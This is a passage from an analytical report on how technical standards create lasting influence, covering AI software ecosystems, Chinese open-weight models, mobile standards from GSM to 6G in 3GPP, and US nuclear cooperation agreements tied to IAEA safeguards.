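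That control gives rivals and large customers a reason to pay for alternatives. AMD's version copies much of CUDA's structure so that programmers can convert their code partly automatically. Programs written in PyTorch, a free toolkit that most AI researchers use, can run on any chip whose maker supplies the software layer beneath it. Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, CANN, runs on its Ascend processors. In August 2025 Huawei said it would open CANN's source code so that outside programmers could help it catch up.

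American export rules have helped Huawei's CANN by making Nvidia's best chips hard for Chinese firms to buy. CUDA's large user base is little help to a company that can't get the hardware. Huawei has no comparable reason to replace MCP, because nobody can withdraw it.

For a firm that wants income from its lead, CUDA is clearly a better example to follow than MCP. CUDA has held its position for almost two decades, and substitutes that lack its libraries may take many more years to matter outside China. But a government that wants rivals to keep using its terms after they catch up may learn more from MCP.

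### Chinese open-weight models as a default

The model itself can also become a default. DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Low prices are a large part of these models' appeal. The Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro costs $3.96 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model produces), while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20.

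American companies now distribute and use some Chinese AI models. AWS began offering Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to its customers in October 2026, and Microsoft had already made DeepSeek's R1 available on its cloud. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta had used Alibaba's Qwen and other models to train one of its own. These cases show that Chinese models are acceptable to companies with good alternatives, though a model's availability on a cloud service doesn't mean that many customers use it. The US government has also begun to close part of the market, ordering its civilian agencies in late October 2026 to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems.

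In the opinion article *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that cheap open-weight models could entrench Chinese standards abroad. They cite a Chinese security requirement that developers sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 percent contain "illegal and negative" information, which includes politically sensitive material. A model trained on the remaining data may repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan even when someone in another country runs it on their own computer with the basic filters removed.

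This exports a rule more directly than anything in MCP does, because the user gets the effect of the rule without having agreed to it. But she isn't tied to it. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 in early 2025 to answer questions that the original avoided. Changing models is also fairly easy, partly because many developers, including DeepSeek, accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced for its own models. The spread of this format has made it easier for OpenAI to lose customers, who can switch to DeepSeek, or back, without rewriting much of their programs.

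Wong and Fedasiuk think Chinese influence is most likely to last where companies supply models together with data centres and networks. They estimate that Chinese investment and contracts for digital infrastructure have totalled more than $22 billion in 106 countries since 2017. A ministry can replace a model in weeks, but it may keep a data centre for ten years or more.

### What the formal standards bodies have left to decide

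ISO and the IEC have had a joint committee on AI, SC 42, since 2017, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023 and sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. An auditor can certify that a company has assessed the risks of those systems and made people responsible for them, but doesn't test whether a model will help someone write malware. Companies can follow this standard whether or not they use MCP, so the committee and the protocol's maintainers have hardly competed.

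China is very active in these bodies. According to official Chinese figures that Wong and Fedasiuk cite, it made 505 proposals to ISO and the IEC in 2025, many of them on AI and the internet, and tried to lead work on 285 international standards. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge debate over whether the numbers reflect real skill or an effort to maximise volume. Like counts of committee posts, these figures are limited evidence of influence.

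The US government has been more inclined to work with what companies have already built. Early in 2026 NIST, its standards agency, started an initiative on agents that covers security, identity and open protocols. By October it had also joined the Agentic AI Foundation as an associate member, so unlike in the OSI years, it is part of the forum that already hosts the working protocol.

OpenAI wants Washington to be more ambitious and lead the work on international AI standards. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, calls for a mechanism to make national and international standards for the most advanced models compatible, and for common ways to measure what models can do and report incidents. OpenAI wants these to cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors. According to Mint's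 *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*, OpenAI argues that the United States should lead because it is at the forefront of AI and has influence in finance, trade and defence networks. OpenAI expects a fragmented system to take hold if the United States doesn't lead.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, an effort meant to give institutions in different countries enough shared technical language to trust each other's work. Like the country that proposed aircraft tests its own aircraft already passed, OpenAI would benefit from measurements that suit its own models. Still, common measurements are needed. Agreeing on how to measure a model's ability to break into computers is largely a coordination problem, and the developers with the most capable models can write the first workable test.

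In a separate set of pledges that September, OpenAI promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. This is a collaboration problem, so a way to check that competitors have also stopped helps much more than a good first draft.

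## How mobile phone standards were decided, from GSM to 5G

Mobile phone companies have agreed on a new generation of technology about once a decade since the 1980s. Each generation reopened the main technical choices, so the leader in one had to compete again for influence over the next. The companies negotiated more formally than AI developers have over MCP, and their papers and votes show what many of them wanted before the outcome was decided.

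### How companies write a standard together

Since 1998 they have done most of this work in the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), an alliance of standards bodies. It now has seven partners, two from Japan and one each from Europe, the United States, China, South Korea and India. A company joins through one of these bodies and sends its own engineers to the meetings. A new generation goes through roughly these steps:

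1. In a study phase, companies discuss what the system should do and compare ways of doing it.
2. At least four companies back a proposal to write a particular specification.
3. Companies submit technical papers, known as contributions. A moderator, who usually works for one of the companies, groups them and drafts text for the meeting to accept or change.
4. The members decide, by consensus if they can.
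5. 3GPP publishes the finished specifications as a numbered release. The partner bodies turn them into national or regional standards, and the ITU considers them for its own list of approved systems.

The working procedures of 3GPP (2025) define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, so it doesn't have to be unanimous. If the members can't reach consensus, the chair can call a vote, and a proposal needs 71 percent of the votes cast to pass. When 100 members vote, 30 can block a proposal. A group of companies under common ownership can cast up to 16 votes, so two very large groups could in theory block it by themselves.

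The chair also has some power over the agenda. When members have to choose between options A and B, the chair puts each to a separate yes-or-no vote and picks which comes first. If half prefer A and half prefer B, but nearly all would accept either to avoid delay, the option voted on first will probably pass.

Companies need to attend meetings regularly to vote. A member normally gains its vote at the second meeting it attends in person and loses it after missing three in-person meetings in a row. Hayes's *Procedures for the New Age* recounts that members also used to have to vote in the room or send someone with a proxy. A small company with one good idea may therefore need a larger company to argue for it.

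Companies negotiate patent fees separately from the standard itself. A standard-essential patent is one that anyone implementing the standard must use. Suppose a patented technique saves 50 cents per phone compared with a free alternative. Before the standard is settled, the patent's owner can't charge much more than 50 cents. Once every network depends on the technique, a phone maker can't switch, and the owner could demand $20.

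To prevent this, 3GPP asks members to declare patents they think may be essential as early as possible. Its partner bodies are expected to encourage members to license these patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The rules don't define a fair price, so companies negotiate one and sometimes go to court.

### Europe commits to GSM

In 1982 European telephone administrations set up a committee called Groupe Spécial Mobile to design a digital system that would work across borders. The main second-generation (2G) standard, GSM, was named after the committee's initials. Members tested eight experimental systems in Paris in 1986. France and West Germany favoured a wide-channel radio design in which their companies had invested, but most other countries wanted narrower channels. France and West Germany accepted the narrower channels in 1987.

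That September, operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum committing them to open GSM networks in 1991. This largely solved the problem Farrell and Saloner described, in which each firm waits for the others to move first. Manufacturers could design equipment for a large market they knew was coming, and operators could order it without worrying that their neighbours wouldn't. The first call on a commercial GSM network took place in Finland in July 1991.

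No single country had a clear technical lead at this stage. The Nordic countries had run a shared analogue network since 1981, and American companies had developed cellular telephony and made much of the best equipment. But American regulators let carriers choose their own digital systems, and the carriers chose four different ones. One was CDMA, developed by the Californian company Qualcomm. Phones on a GSM channel take turns to transmit, whereas CDMA phones transmit at the same time, each using a different code that lets the base station separate the calls.

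CDMA could fit more calls than GSM into the same frequencies, although engineers argued for years about how many more. It entered commercial service only in 1995, by which time operators in dozens of countries had chosen GSM. An operator that picked CDMA had fewer phones to offer, and its customers couldn't use them in most of Europe.

Japan's system, PDC, began service in 1993 and was advanced for its time. From 1999 its users could read email and simple web pages on their phones through a service called i-mode, well before this was common elsewhere. But Japan's dominant operator, NTT, had developed PDC with Japanese suppliers for Japanese frequencies. A foreign operator that chose PDC would have given up cheap GSM equipment and roaming. In early 2004 GSM had more than a billion users and PDC had about 60 million.

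The best evidence that carriers chose GSM even when they had alternatives comes from the United States. In 2001 two large carriers, AT&T Wireless and Cingular, began replacing their American 2G system with GSM. They wanted cheaper equipment and an easier upgrade path, and no European government could force them to switch.

### An American company's patents in a European standard

European operators at first wanted suppliers to license their GSM patents on very generous terms. The American manufacturer Motorola, which held the largest number of essential patents, refused. It preferred to exchange licences with a few companies that had valuable patents of their own. Companies without such patents had to pay much more for licences or stay out of the market.

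*Intellectual property rights, strategic technology agreements and market structure* (Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen, 2002) compared the ownership of these patents with firms' technology agreements and the structure of the market. It found that Motorola's strong position allowed the company to dictate who could enter the early GSM market. The paper is persuasive about who could get a licence, but less so about why the leading firms succeeded, because a company with excellent engineers is likely to have more patents, more partners and better products even if the patents contribute little to its sales.

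Europe's agreement on a common system didn't guarantee European companies all the income from it. Motorola, an American company, gained a great deal from GSM even though the United States had not adopted a single standard.

### Ericsson, Qualcomm and the 3G family

Qualcomm had the most experience with CDMA, and the main proposals for the third generation (3G) all used some form of it. But Ericsson and Nokia designed a version called W-CDMA that suited operators with GSM networks. NTT's mobile company, DoCoMo, worked with them, partly so that Japan wouldn't again be alone in using its standard. Siemens, Alcatel and others backed a competing proposal, TD-CDMA.

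In January 1998, ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, voted on two competing radio technologies, W-CDMA and TD-CDMA. W-CDMA received about 61 percent of the vote, short of the 71 percent it needed, so the two sides divided the radio spectrum. W-CDMA would use paired bands, which have one band for sending and another for receiving. TD-CDMA would use unpaired bands, where phones and base stations take turns on the same frequencies. The supermajority rule had enabled the smaller side to get part of the spectrum, but the paired bands were far more important commercially.

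Qualcomm wanted W-CDMA changed to fit better with existing CDMA networks, and said it would not license its essential patents otherwise. Ericsson had patents that it said covered Qualcomm's system, and the companies had been suing each other since 1996. In a March 1999 settlement, they licensed their patents to each other, Ericsson bought Qualcomm's network equipment business, and both agreed to support a family of CDMA standards.

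The ITU approved five 3G radio systems in 2000, including W-CDMA and Qualcomm's CDMA2000. Most GSM operators chose W-CDMA, and CDMA2000 did well mainly in the United States, South Korea and part of the Japanese market. Qualcomm had failed to get the specification it wanted, but it collected royalties on both systems because its early work on CDMA had given it patents that W-CDMA's backers couldn't avoid.

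The family also included a Chinese system, TD-SCDMA, which the state-owned company Datang developed with Siemens. China waited until January 2009 to issue 3G licences, which gave the system time to mature, and then assigned it to China Mobile, the country's largest operator. TD-SCDMA reached more than 200 million users but hardly spread abroad.

China's market was large enough to sustain a separate standard, but its size gave foreign operators no reason to adopt that standard. Chinese companies gained experience writing specifications and using unpaired bands. They later used this experience in 4G to work on a version for unpaired bands within the common standard.

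### WiMAX's three-year head start

WiMAX seemed to have a good chance of becoming the main fourth-generation (4G) standard. Engineers at the IEEE, a US-based professional body, finished its mobile version in 2005, and Intel planned to build it into laptops, as it had done with Wi-Fi. South Korean operators opened a service based on it in June 2006, and the American carrier Sprint followed in Baltimore in 2008. The first commercial network using LTE, 3GPP's 4G standard, didn't open until December 2009.

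WiMAX and LTE used similar radio techniques, so operators had no obvious technical reason to wait for LTE. But most already ran networks built to 3GPP's standards, and these networks had more than three billion users worldwide. LTE was designed to work with them, so an operator could introduce it in city centres first and phones could return to 3G elsewhere. A new WiMAX operator had to cover the whole country before it could offer the same convenience.

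In Arthur's terms, WiMAX came first but had far fewer users. Expectations also worked against it. Verizon, an American carrier that used CDMA, announced in 2007 that it would move to LTE, and a year later Qualcomm abandoned its own 4G system. Equipment makers could then see that nearly all the large operators would buy LTE. Sprint announced its switch to LTE in 2011 and closed its WiMAX network in 2016.

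Intel brought WiMAX to market three years before LTE, but this modest lead ended with few lasting rules in place. The lead might have been enough to set more of them if WiMAX had attracted most of the large operators by 2008. LTE's supporters used those three years to make sure that existing customers could move to their system gradually.

### The division of 5G's error-correcting codes

Huawei was much stronger by the time work on the fifth generation (5G) began. Its most famous contribution was in channel coding, which adds extra information to a transmission so that the receiver can correct errors. The simplest code sends each bit three times, and the receiver takes the majority. If 000 arrives as 010, the receiver still reads 0. This makes the message three times as long, but good codes correct many more errors with much less repetition.

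Two candidates for 5G were low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes and polar codes. Robert Gallager invented LDPC codes at MIT around 1960. They add checks that each cover a small number of bits, and the receiver goes back and forth between the checks until the bits satisfy them all. The Turkish professor Erdal Arıkan published the idea of polar codes in 2008. Polar codes combine bits so that some positions become very reliable and others nearly useless, then put the message in the reliable positions and known values in the rest.

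In August 2016 the working group agreed to choose a code for mobile broadband data at its next meeting, in Lisbon that October, according to AccelerComm et al.'s *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016). In Lisbon, nearly thirty companies and institutes, including Qualcomm, Samsung, Nokia and Intel, backed LDPC, while Huawei and a mostly Chinese group wanted polar codes. Ericsson, Orange and LG were among those who had doubts about both, and they warned in AccelerComm et al.'s *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016) that polar codes had no commercial implementations yet.

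The Lisbon meeting chose LDPC for large blocks of data and left the rest undecided. The following month in Reno, Nevada, the group chose LDPC for all data and polar codes for the control channel, which carries short instructions such as when a phone may transmit. An attendee described this split in a reader comment on 3G4G's *5G New Radio (NR) Architecture Options* (2016). Signals Research Group's *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016) called it "an agreement of sorts". The same split appears in 3GPP's *RAN77 webinar summary* (2017).

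The outcome was technically reasonable, though it also looks like a political compromise. LDPC decoders can process large blocks quickly because they do many checks in parallel, and polar codes work well on short messages. In simulations that companies had presented in August, polar codes needed about 30 percent less signal power (1.5 decibels) than 4G's control code at equal complexity. We therefore can't tell how much of Huawei's success came from bargaining and how much from having the better code for short messages.

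Huawei had helped get polar codes ready for the standard. Arıkan said that without Huawei's directors and engineers, the codes would not have gone from laboratory to standard in under ten years, according to eeNews Europe's *Huawei honours Turkish professor for 5G polar codes*. Huawei presents the adoption as a triumph of basic research, but the company had also wanted polar codes used for data and failed to get them adopted for that purpose.

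Companies didn't divide strictly by nationality. A Chinese blog post, *华为主推的Polar Code提案内容*, lists ZTE, China Mobile, OPPO and Xiaomi among the supporters of the Reno proposal. But Lenovo, also Chinese, had supported LDPC in Lisbon. When the Chinese public heard about this in 2018, so many people accused Lenovo of disloyalty that its founder had to defend it.

India tried to influence 5G from outside the main specification. Its standards body submitted a variant called 5Gi, designed to cover rural villages with fewer base stations. Independent groups evaluated candidate systems for the ITU between October 2018 and February 2020, and the ITU later approved 5Gi alongside 3GPP's version. Indian operators were reluctant to adopt 5Gi because they worried that a separate version would make equipment more expensive. The standards body then agreed to merge 5Gi into 3GPP's specifications.

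### What counts of contributions and patents leave out

Huawei usually comes first in counts of both 5G contributions and declared 5G patents. These counts are an imperfect measure of who set the standard, though people often use them as one. They give a minor correction the same weight as a basic design, and a company can raise its total by splitting one idea into several papers or resubmitting a failed proposal.

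A recent discussion of 6G shows why credit is hard to assign. 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026) records the views of fourteen companies and institutes on how to measure the chip area a decoder needs. Several proposed their own formulas, many of them similar. If the group adopts a combination of these, a count of contributions won't show whose reasoning persuaded the others.

Patent declarations have a different weakness. Companies decide for themselves which patents to declare, and ETSI doesn't check whether those patents are essential to the standard. A company that fails to declare a patent may have trouble enforcing it later, while declaring too many has little downside. In a 2005 assessment of declared 3G patents by David Goodman and Robert Myers, engineers judged only about a fifth of them essential.

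Attending meetings can also help a company obtain patents. An engineer who hears a detail under discussion can file a patent on one way of handling it, then argue for putting that method into the standard. A large patent portfolio may therefore reflect a company's skill in the process as well as its inventions. *The Limits to IPR Standardization Policies as Evidenced by Strategic Patenting* compares patenting in GSM with patenting in 3G, which was covered by a policy ETSI had written after its earlier difficulties.

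The two 5G codes also differ in their patent status. ABI Research's *5G NR Coding Schemes* points out that the basic patents on LDPC have expired, while those on polar codes are still in force. Its search found LDPC patents spread among many companies, with Samsung ahead but not dominant. It warns that such a search can't show which patents are essential to 5G.

Passalacqua's thesis, *Power Shifts in International Standardization* (2023), tries to explain why some countries have more influence than others. It compares China, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European countries in 3G, 4G and 5G, a total of 18 cases. Countries led most consistently when they had strong innovation, a large economy and a domestic system in which government and industry worked well together. Passalacqua concludes that the domestic system became crucial when countries were about equal in technology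 and economic size.

This supports Mattli and Büthe's argument about institutional fit, and adds market size, which Drezner emphasises. But Passalacqua tests four conditions, which can combine in 16 ways, so having only 18 cases makes it hard to separate their effects. The thesis also assumes that companies reflect their home countries' preferences. Lenovo's support for LDPC in Lisbon is a clear exception.

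### What the patents cost on a $400 phone

Royalties offer another way to compare companies, because a phone maker will resist paying for patents it doesn't need. Several companies have published the rates they ask for phones that use 5G and earlier generations. On a phone with a wholesale price of $400, they work out as follows, with a euro worth $1.17:

| Patent owner | Published rate | Charge |
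|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm | 3.25% of the price, counting at most $400 | $13.00 |
| Ericsson | $5, less for cheap phones | $5.00 |
| Nokia | €3 | about $3.50 |
| Huawei | A percentage of the price, up to $2.50 | at most $2.50 |

The total is about $24, or 6 percent of the price. On a $1,000 phone it would still be about $24, because of Qualcomm's limit. Actual payments are often lower, since large buyers negotiate and a phone maker with its own patents can use them to offset what it owes. The table also leaves out other patent owners who will ask for money, so it doesn't show the full cost.

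Qualcomm asks for at least five times as much in patent royalties as Huawei, although Huawei comes first in most counts of declared 5G patents. Part of the difference comes from Qualcomm's patents on earlier generations, which 5G phones still support. Its chips also matter, because for years it sold them only to phone makers that had licensed its patents. The US Federal Trade Commission sued over this practice and won in 2019, but an appeals court reversed the decision the next year.

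Huawei said it earned $560 million from licensing in 2022, while Qualcomm's licensing business took in about $6.4 billion in its 2022 financial year. Licensing made up less than 1 percent of Huawei's revenue, so the company depended on selling equipment and phones, which required other companies' chips and software.

### Why influence over 5G didn't protect Huawei

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department barred American suppliers from selling to Huawei without a licence. Google stopped providing its apps for new Huawei phones. In 2020 the department extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Huawei shipped about 240 million phones in 2019 and only about 35 million in 2021, though part of the fall came from selling its Honor brand.

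Huawei could claim royalties on its patents but couldn't use them to obtain chips. It had promised to license the patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, so it couldn't easily retaliate by refusing to license them to American companies. It could sue companies that didn't pay, and in 2020 it sued Verizon, which settled the following year. Nobody needed Huawei's permission to read 3GPP's specifications or build products to them.

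The common standard may even have made Huawei easier to exclude. Kennedy School Review's *State Influence and Technical Standards* argues that Huawei's popularity strengthens its position by leading other companies to adopt standards it has set. But in 5G, Huawei has to follow the same 3GPP specifications as Ericsson and Nokia. When Britain ordered its operators in July 2020 to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027, the operators faced a large bill for new base stations, but their customers could keep their phones.

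Huawei kept its place in the standards meetings. After the 2019 restrictions, some American companies stopped discussing technical details with its engineers for fear of breaking the law, and so lost some influence over the standards. The US government was willing to cut off Huawei's chips, but it didn't want American engineers to withdraw from standards work while Huawei's continued, so in June 2020 the Commerce Department allowed American companies to share technology with Huawei to develop standards.

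Polar codes also remained in the standard, and American 5G networks use them for control messages even though the large carriers have no Huawei equipment. Judged by whether rivals keep a leader's terms, Huawei's technical influence has lasted well, but it did little to make up for the company's lack of a secure supply of chips.

### The 6G talks start from 5G

3GPP agreed on the scope of its sixth-generation (6G) radio study in June 2025. According to 3GPP's *FL summary #2 for AI 11.4.1 on Control Channel Coding* (2025), 5G's waveforms, the basic shape of its radio signals, are the benchmark for other proposals, and 5G's LDPC and polar codes are the baseline for error correction. Anyone proposing an alternative has to show that it improves on 5G's design enough to justify the change.

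At a meeting in Gothenburg in February 2026, the companies discussed how to extend the LDPC code to faster connections. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, expected 6G to need two to four times 5G's peak data rate. One option in the moderator's draft would double the largest block of data the code can handle. Ericsson pointed out that an additional decoder could take up more of the chip or leave less capacity for other functions. Lenovo wanted 5G and 6G to share as much hardware as possible.

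Because of these costs, the 2016 decision still influences 6G, even though engineers are free to reconsider it. The moderator had already drafted an observation that 5G's code for the shortest control messages has faults worth studying, and the engineers may have agreed to it. AccelerComm and Orange, which had doubts about both codes in 2016, were now proposing ways to measure the chip area of LDPC decoders. They had apparently accepted the baseline and were trying to influence how the group would improve it.

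Huawei, ZTE and vivo submitted papers to the meeting, as did Apple, Qualcomm, Ericsson, Nokia and India's Jio. ZTE, which is also under suspicion in Washington, supplied the moderator who drafted the proposals on coding. Apple had supplied the moderator for control-channel coding the previous August. Moderators choose the wording that everyone else has to respond to, though they can't impose a result.

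Governments have been less united. In February 2024 the United States and nine other countries, not including China, published joint principles for secure and open 6G networks. The principles are not binding, and companies have continued to work on a single specification. A split would be expensive for all of them, since a phone maker would have to support two systems or give up part of the world market.

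The ITU planned to settle its minimum requirements for 6G in 2026 and start accepting candidate systems in 2027, with approval around 2030. 3GPP doesn't expect to finish its first full 6G specifications before 2029. Until then, a company with a better code or waveform can still try to replace the one used in 5G, but it will need to persuade rivals that have already built the existing one into billions of devices.

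## How the United States tied nuclear supply to safeguards

The US government could cut off Huawei's chips because Huawei had no other source of comparable ones. A supplier in that position can also choose conditional supply, which means providing a technology only to those who accept stated rules on its use. The United States has supplied reactors and nuclear fuel this way since the 1950s, and some writers now want to do the same with AI chips.

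The main condition was that buyers accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections used to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. A plant's operator keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare these with what they can count and measure. If a store held 40 kilograms of plutonium in January and has since received 12 and shipped 10, it should now hold 42. If the inspectors find only 34, the operator has to account for the other 8 kilograms, about the amount inspectors assume a country needs for a first bomb.

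### The American position in 1953

When the United States was the only country with the bomb, it asked for much more than inspection. In June 1946 its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to a United Nations commission that an international authority should own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security. Under his plan, no country could veto punishments, and the United States would give up its own bombs only once the authority was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first and controls afterwards.

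In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a system of reports and inspections for national nuclear programmes. The United States and its allies rejected the proposal as inadequate. David Fischer, a long-serving official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) who wrote its official history in 1997, calls it "not unlike" the system countries accepted twenty years later, except that it would also have covered the two superpowers.

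The American monopoly had produced no agreement, and it soon ended. Congress had banned the sharing of even industrial nuclear information until effective safeguards existed, and for several years the United States, Britain and Canada bought almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, though some American officials had thought it would need as long as 20 years. Britain tested one in 1952.

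The American lead in civil nuclear technology was shrinking too. By 1953 Britain was starting work on a 50-megawatt power station and the Soviet Union on a smaller one. Canada ran a large research reactor. Norway and the Netherlands, which had taken no part in the wartime bomb project, had built a reactor together using Norwegian heavy water. American companies were beginning to worry about losing orders to the British and Canadians.

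The United States was still far ahead in enriched uranium. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Enrichment raises that share, usually to between 3 and 5 percent for a power station and to about 90 percent for a bomb. The plants the United States had built for its weapons could also make reactor fuel, and no other Western country had anything close to their capacity. But other countries could expect to build such plants eventually, and some reactors don't need enriched fuel.

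On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers contribute material to an international agency, which would make it available for peaceful uses such as electricity. He hoped this would also shrink the stockpiles available for bombs. Fischer writes in *Looking back* that by 1957 none of Eisenhower's four main aims for the agency was likely to be met soon. But another part of his programme, direct American help to other countries, grew quickly and became known as Atoms for Peace.

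### How a cooperation agreement worked

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed the government to share civil nuclear technology with countries that signed a cooperation agreement. Officials still call these "123 agreements", after the section of the Act that covers them. An agreement for a power reactor typically worked like this:

1. The United States allowed its companies to sell the reactor and promised enriched uranium to run it.
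2. The buyer pledged to use both for peaceful purposes only.
3. American inspectors could review the reactor's design, check its records and visit it.
4. The buyer needed American consent to pass the material to another country or to reprocess the used fuel, which means chemically separating out the plutonium that forms in a reactor.
5. If the buyer broke these terms, the United States could stop deliveries and ask for its material back.

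A light-water reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two for decades. A country that has paid for a power station therefore has a lot to lose if the next delivery doesn't come, so the supplier keeps its bargaining power long after the sale. Whoever publishes a specification like TCP/IP has nothing comparable to withhold.

Turkey signed the first agreement under the Act in May 1955, and by the end of 1959 the United States had agreements with 42 countries. The Soviet Union competed by offering research reactors and had agreements with 26 countries by 1968. It sent no inspectors, but buyers had to promise peaceful use and return the used fuel, so they could not keep the plutonium in it. Many of the countries that signed with the United States were allies with little wish to buy from the Soviet Union, so their acceptance of inspection is weak evidence of what technology alone could achieve.

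Fischer recounts that American officials had serious doubts about Atoms for Peace while preparing for the 1956 conference on the new agency. By one estimate, a single chemical plant of moderate size would need 40 full-time inspectors. John Hall, who ran the US Atomic Energy Commission's international division, asked whether the country should give up on the programme and answered no. In the American view, other suppliers would take over the market and care less about diversion. American officials have used the same argument in disputes about supply terms ever since.

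### Why so many reactors needed enriched fuel

The value of enriched uranium depended on which reactors people built. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that split other atoms. Ordinary water, which engineers call light water, absorbs some of these neutrons, so a reactor that uses it needs enriched fuel. *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, a series on the blog Soft Machines, points out that engineers designed the main type of light-water reactor for submarines, which needed a compact reactor. The need for enriched fuel was not a problem there because the military had plenty of it.

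Reactors cooled by gas or heavy water could run on natural uranium. In the early years gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. British firms sold one each to Japan and Italy, as Atomic Insights' *Government Support* recounts. If most countries had also bought gas-cooled reactors, the United States would have had much less to withhold.

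Cowan attributes the success of light-water reactors largely to their head start in the US Navy, since they were entrenched by the time other designs were ready for the civilian market. The American government also subsidised their spread abroad. From 1958 it offered loans of up to $135 million for American-type reactors in western Europe, along with a long-term supply of fuel. It sold enriched uranium so cheaply that European governments shelved plans for a joint enrichment plant.

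France's decision is the best evidence of how strong this pull was. France had its own gas-cooled design that ran on natural uranium, and its government disliked depending on Washington. Yet in 1969 it chose light water for its future power stations. More than four in five of the world's power reactors now use light water. Cowan describes the design as widely considered inferior, a claim as hard to test as Arthur's about steam cars. Inferior or not, it gave the United States influence because buyers needed enriched fuel.

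### How the American terms entered the Statute

In March 1954 the State Department gave the Soviet ambassador an outline for the new agency. Moscow was dismissive, and on 1 May Washington replied that it would go ahead with or without the Soviet Union. The United States negotiated a draft with seven friendly countries, five of them chosen because they produced uranium. The eight planned to set up the agency before inviting everyone else. This is very close to what Gruber calls go-it-alone power.

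The Soviet Union agreed to join the talks in July 1955. By then the eight countries had a full draft. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India brought the group to twelve, which made no structural changes to the draft. When the twelve met in early 1956, the United States proposed detailed safeguards modelled on its own cooperation agreements. These became the substance of Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, which gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" they need to see.

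A conference of 82 countries then reviewed the text in New York. The twelve had also drafted the conference rules, which required a two-thirds majority for any amendment and gave delegates little time to propose one. The final Statute was essentially their draft. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957) report in *Atoms for Peace* that every country at the conference supported it, which they found remarkable given the subject. The Statute took effect in July 1957.

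The drafters won this support partly because the Statute required little of members. Every member had to pay its share of the costs, but it had to accept inspection only if it received help from the IAEA or asked for inspection. It could also go on exporting without safeguards.

India was the strongest opponent of the safeguards. Its delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, objected to a clause that let the IAEA hold any plutonium a country didn't immediately need, because it would allow "23 gentlemen in Vienna" to dominate the countries they helped. The French and Swiss delegations found a compromise. India also objected to inspectors following material from one generation to the next. If the IAEA supplied uranium, they could follow the plutonium made from it, then the fuel made from that plutonium, and India might never be free of inspections.

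India also wanted no safeguards on natural uranium, arguing that countries with their own mines would escape them while importers would not. Its new CIRUS reactor, which Canada was supplying, would run on natural uranium. India lost most of these arguments but secured a phrase that limited the IAEA's rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement" in question. This concession mattered for decades, because inspectors visiting one reactor had no right to look at the one next door. The proposer model would predict a concession like this, because India needed American fuel less than most buyers did.

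India had more success with the IAEA's institutions. Its formula for the governing board reserved seats for the five members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" and for the most advanced country in each region that had none of those five. The group of five later grew to ten, including China. The leaders therefore have a permanent share of control, but others can join them by catching up. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, who has studied the IAEA's archives, also gives developing countries a larger role in the negotiations than accounts focused on the superpowers.

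Thailand proposed the other important change, apparently at American prompting. Its clause let the IAEA inspect any of a country's nuclear activities if that country asked. Delegates thought such a request so unlikely that they didn't work out who would pay for the inspections. The clause later became a legal basis for inspecting a country's entire nuclear program.

Eisenhower's idea of an international fuel bank had little success. The United States offered the IAEA 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, but many members of Congress preferred to supply countries directly so that the United States could choose who received its material. The IAEA came mainly to inspect what others supplied. Most American agreements already provided for the IAEA to take over inspections eventually.

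### The exception for Europe

In 1957 France, West Germany, Italy and the three Benelux countries set up Euratom, a joint nuclear organisation with its own inspectors. With American encouragement, its treaty described the inspectors' access in nearly the same words as the IAEA's Statute. In 1958 the United States agreed to let Euratom check its own members' use of American fuel, a privilege it gave nobody else, and the Soviet Union called this self-inspection.

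The United States exempted Euratom from international inspection to get something it wanted more. In *Sharing Knowledge, Shaping Europe* (2016), the historian John Krige describes how American officials used nuclear cooperation to support European integration and to draw allies away from national weapons programmes. American firms also wanted the orders. But the exemption made it harder to insist on international inspectors in other countries, such as Japan. Euratom's members without nuclear weapons accepted IAEA inspection in a 1973 agreement, under which the IAEA verifies Euratom's findings without repeating all its work.

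### From single plants to whole countries

The Statute gave the IAEA the power to inspect but little detail on how. Its board filled this in through a series of documents, which people usually call by their numbers as information circulars, or INFCIRCs:

| Document | Year approved | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/26 | 1961 | Small reactors, mostly for research |
| INFCIRC/66 | 1965 | Reactors of any size, later also reprocessing and fuel plants |
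| INFCIRC/153 | 1971 | All nuclear material in peaceful use in a country |
| Additional Protocol | 1997 | Wider access and reporting, to help find undeclared activities |

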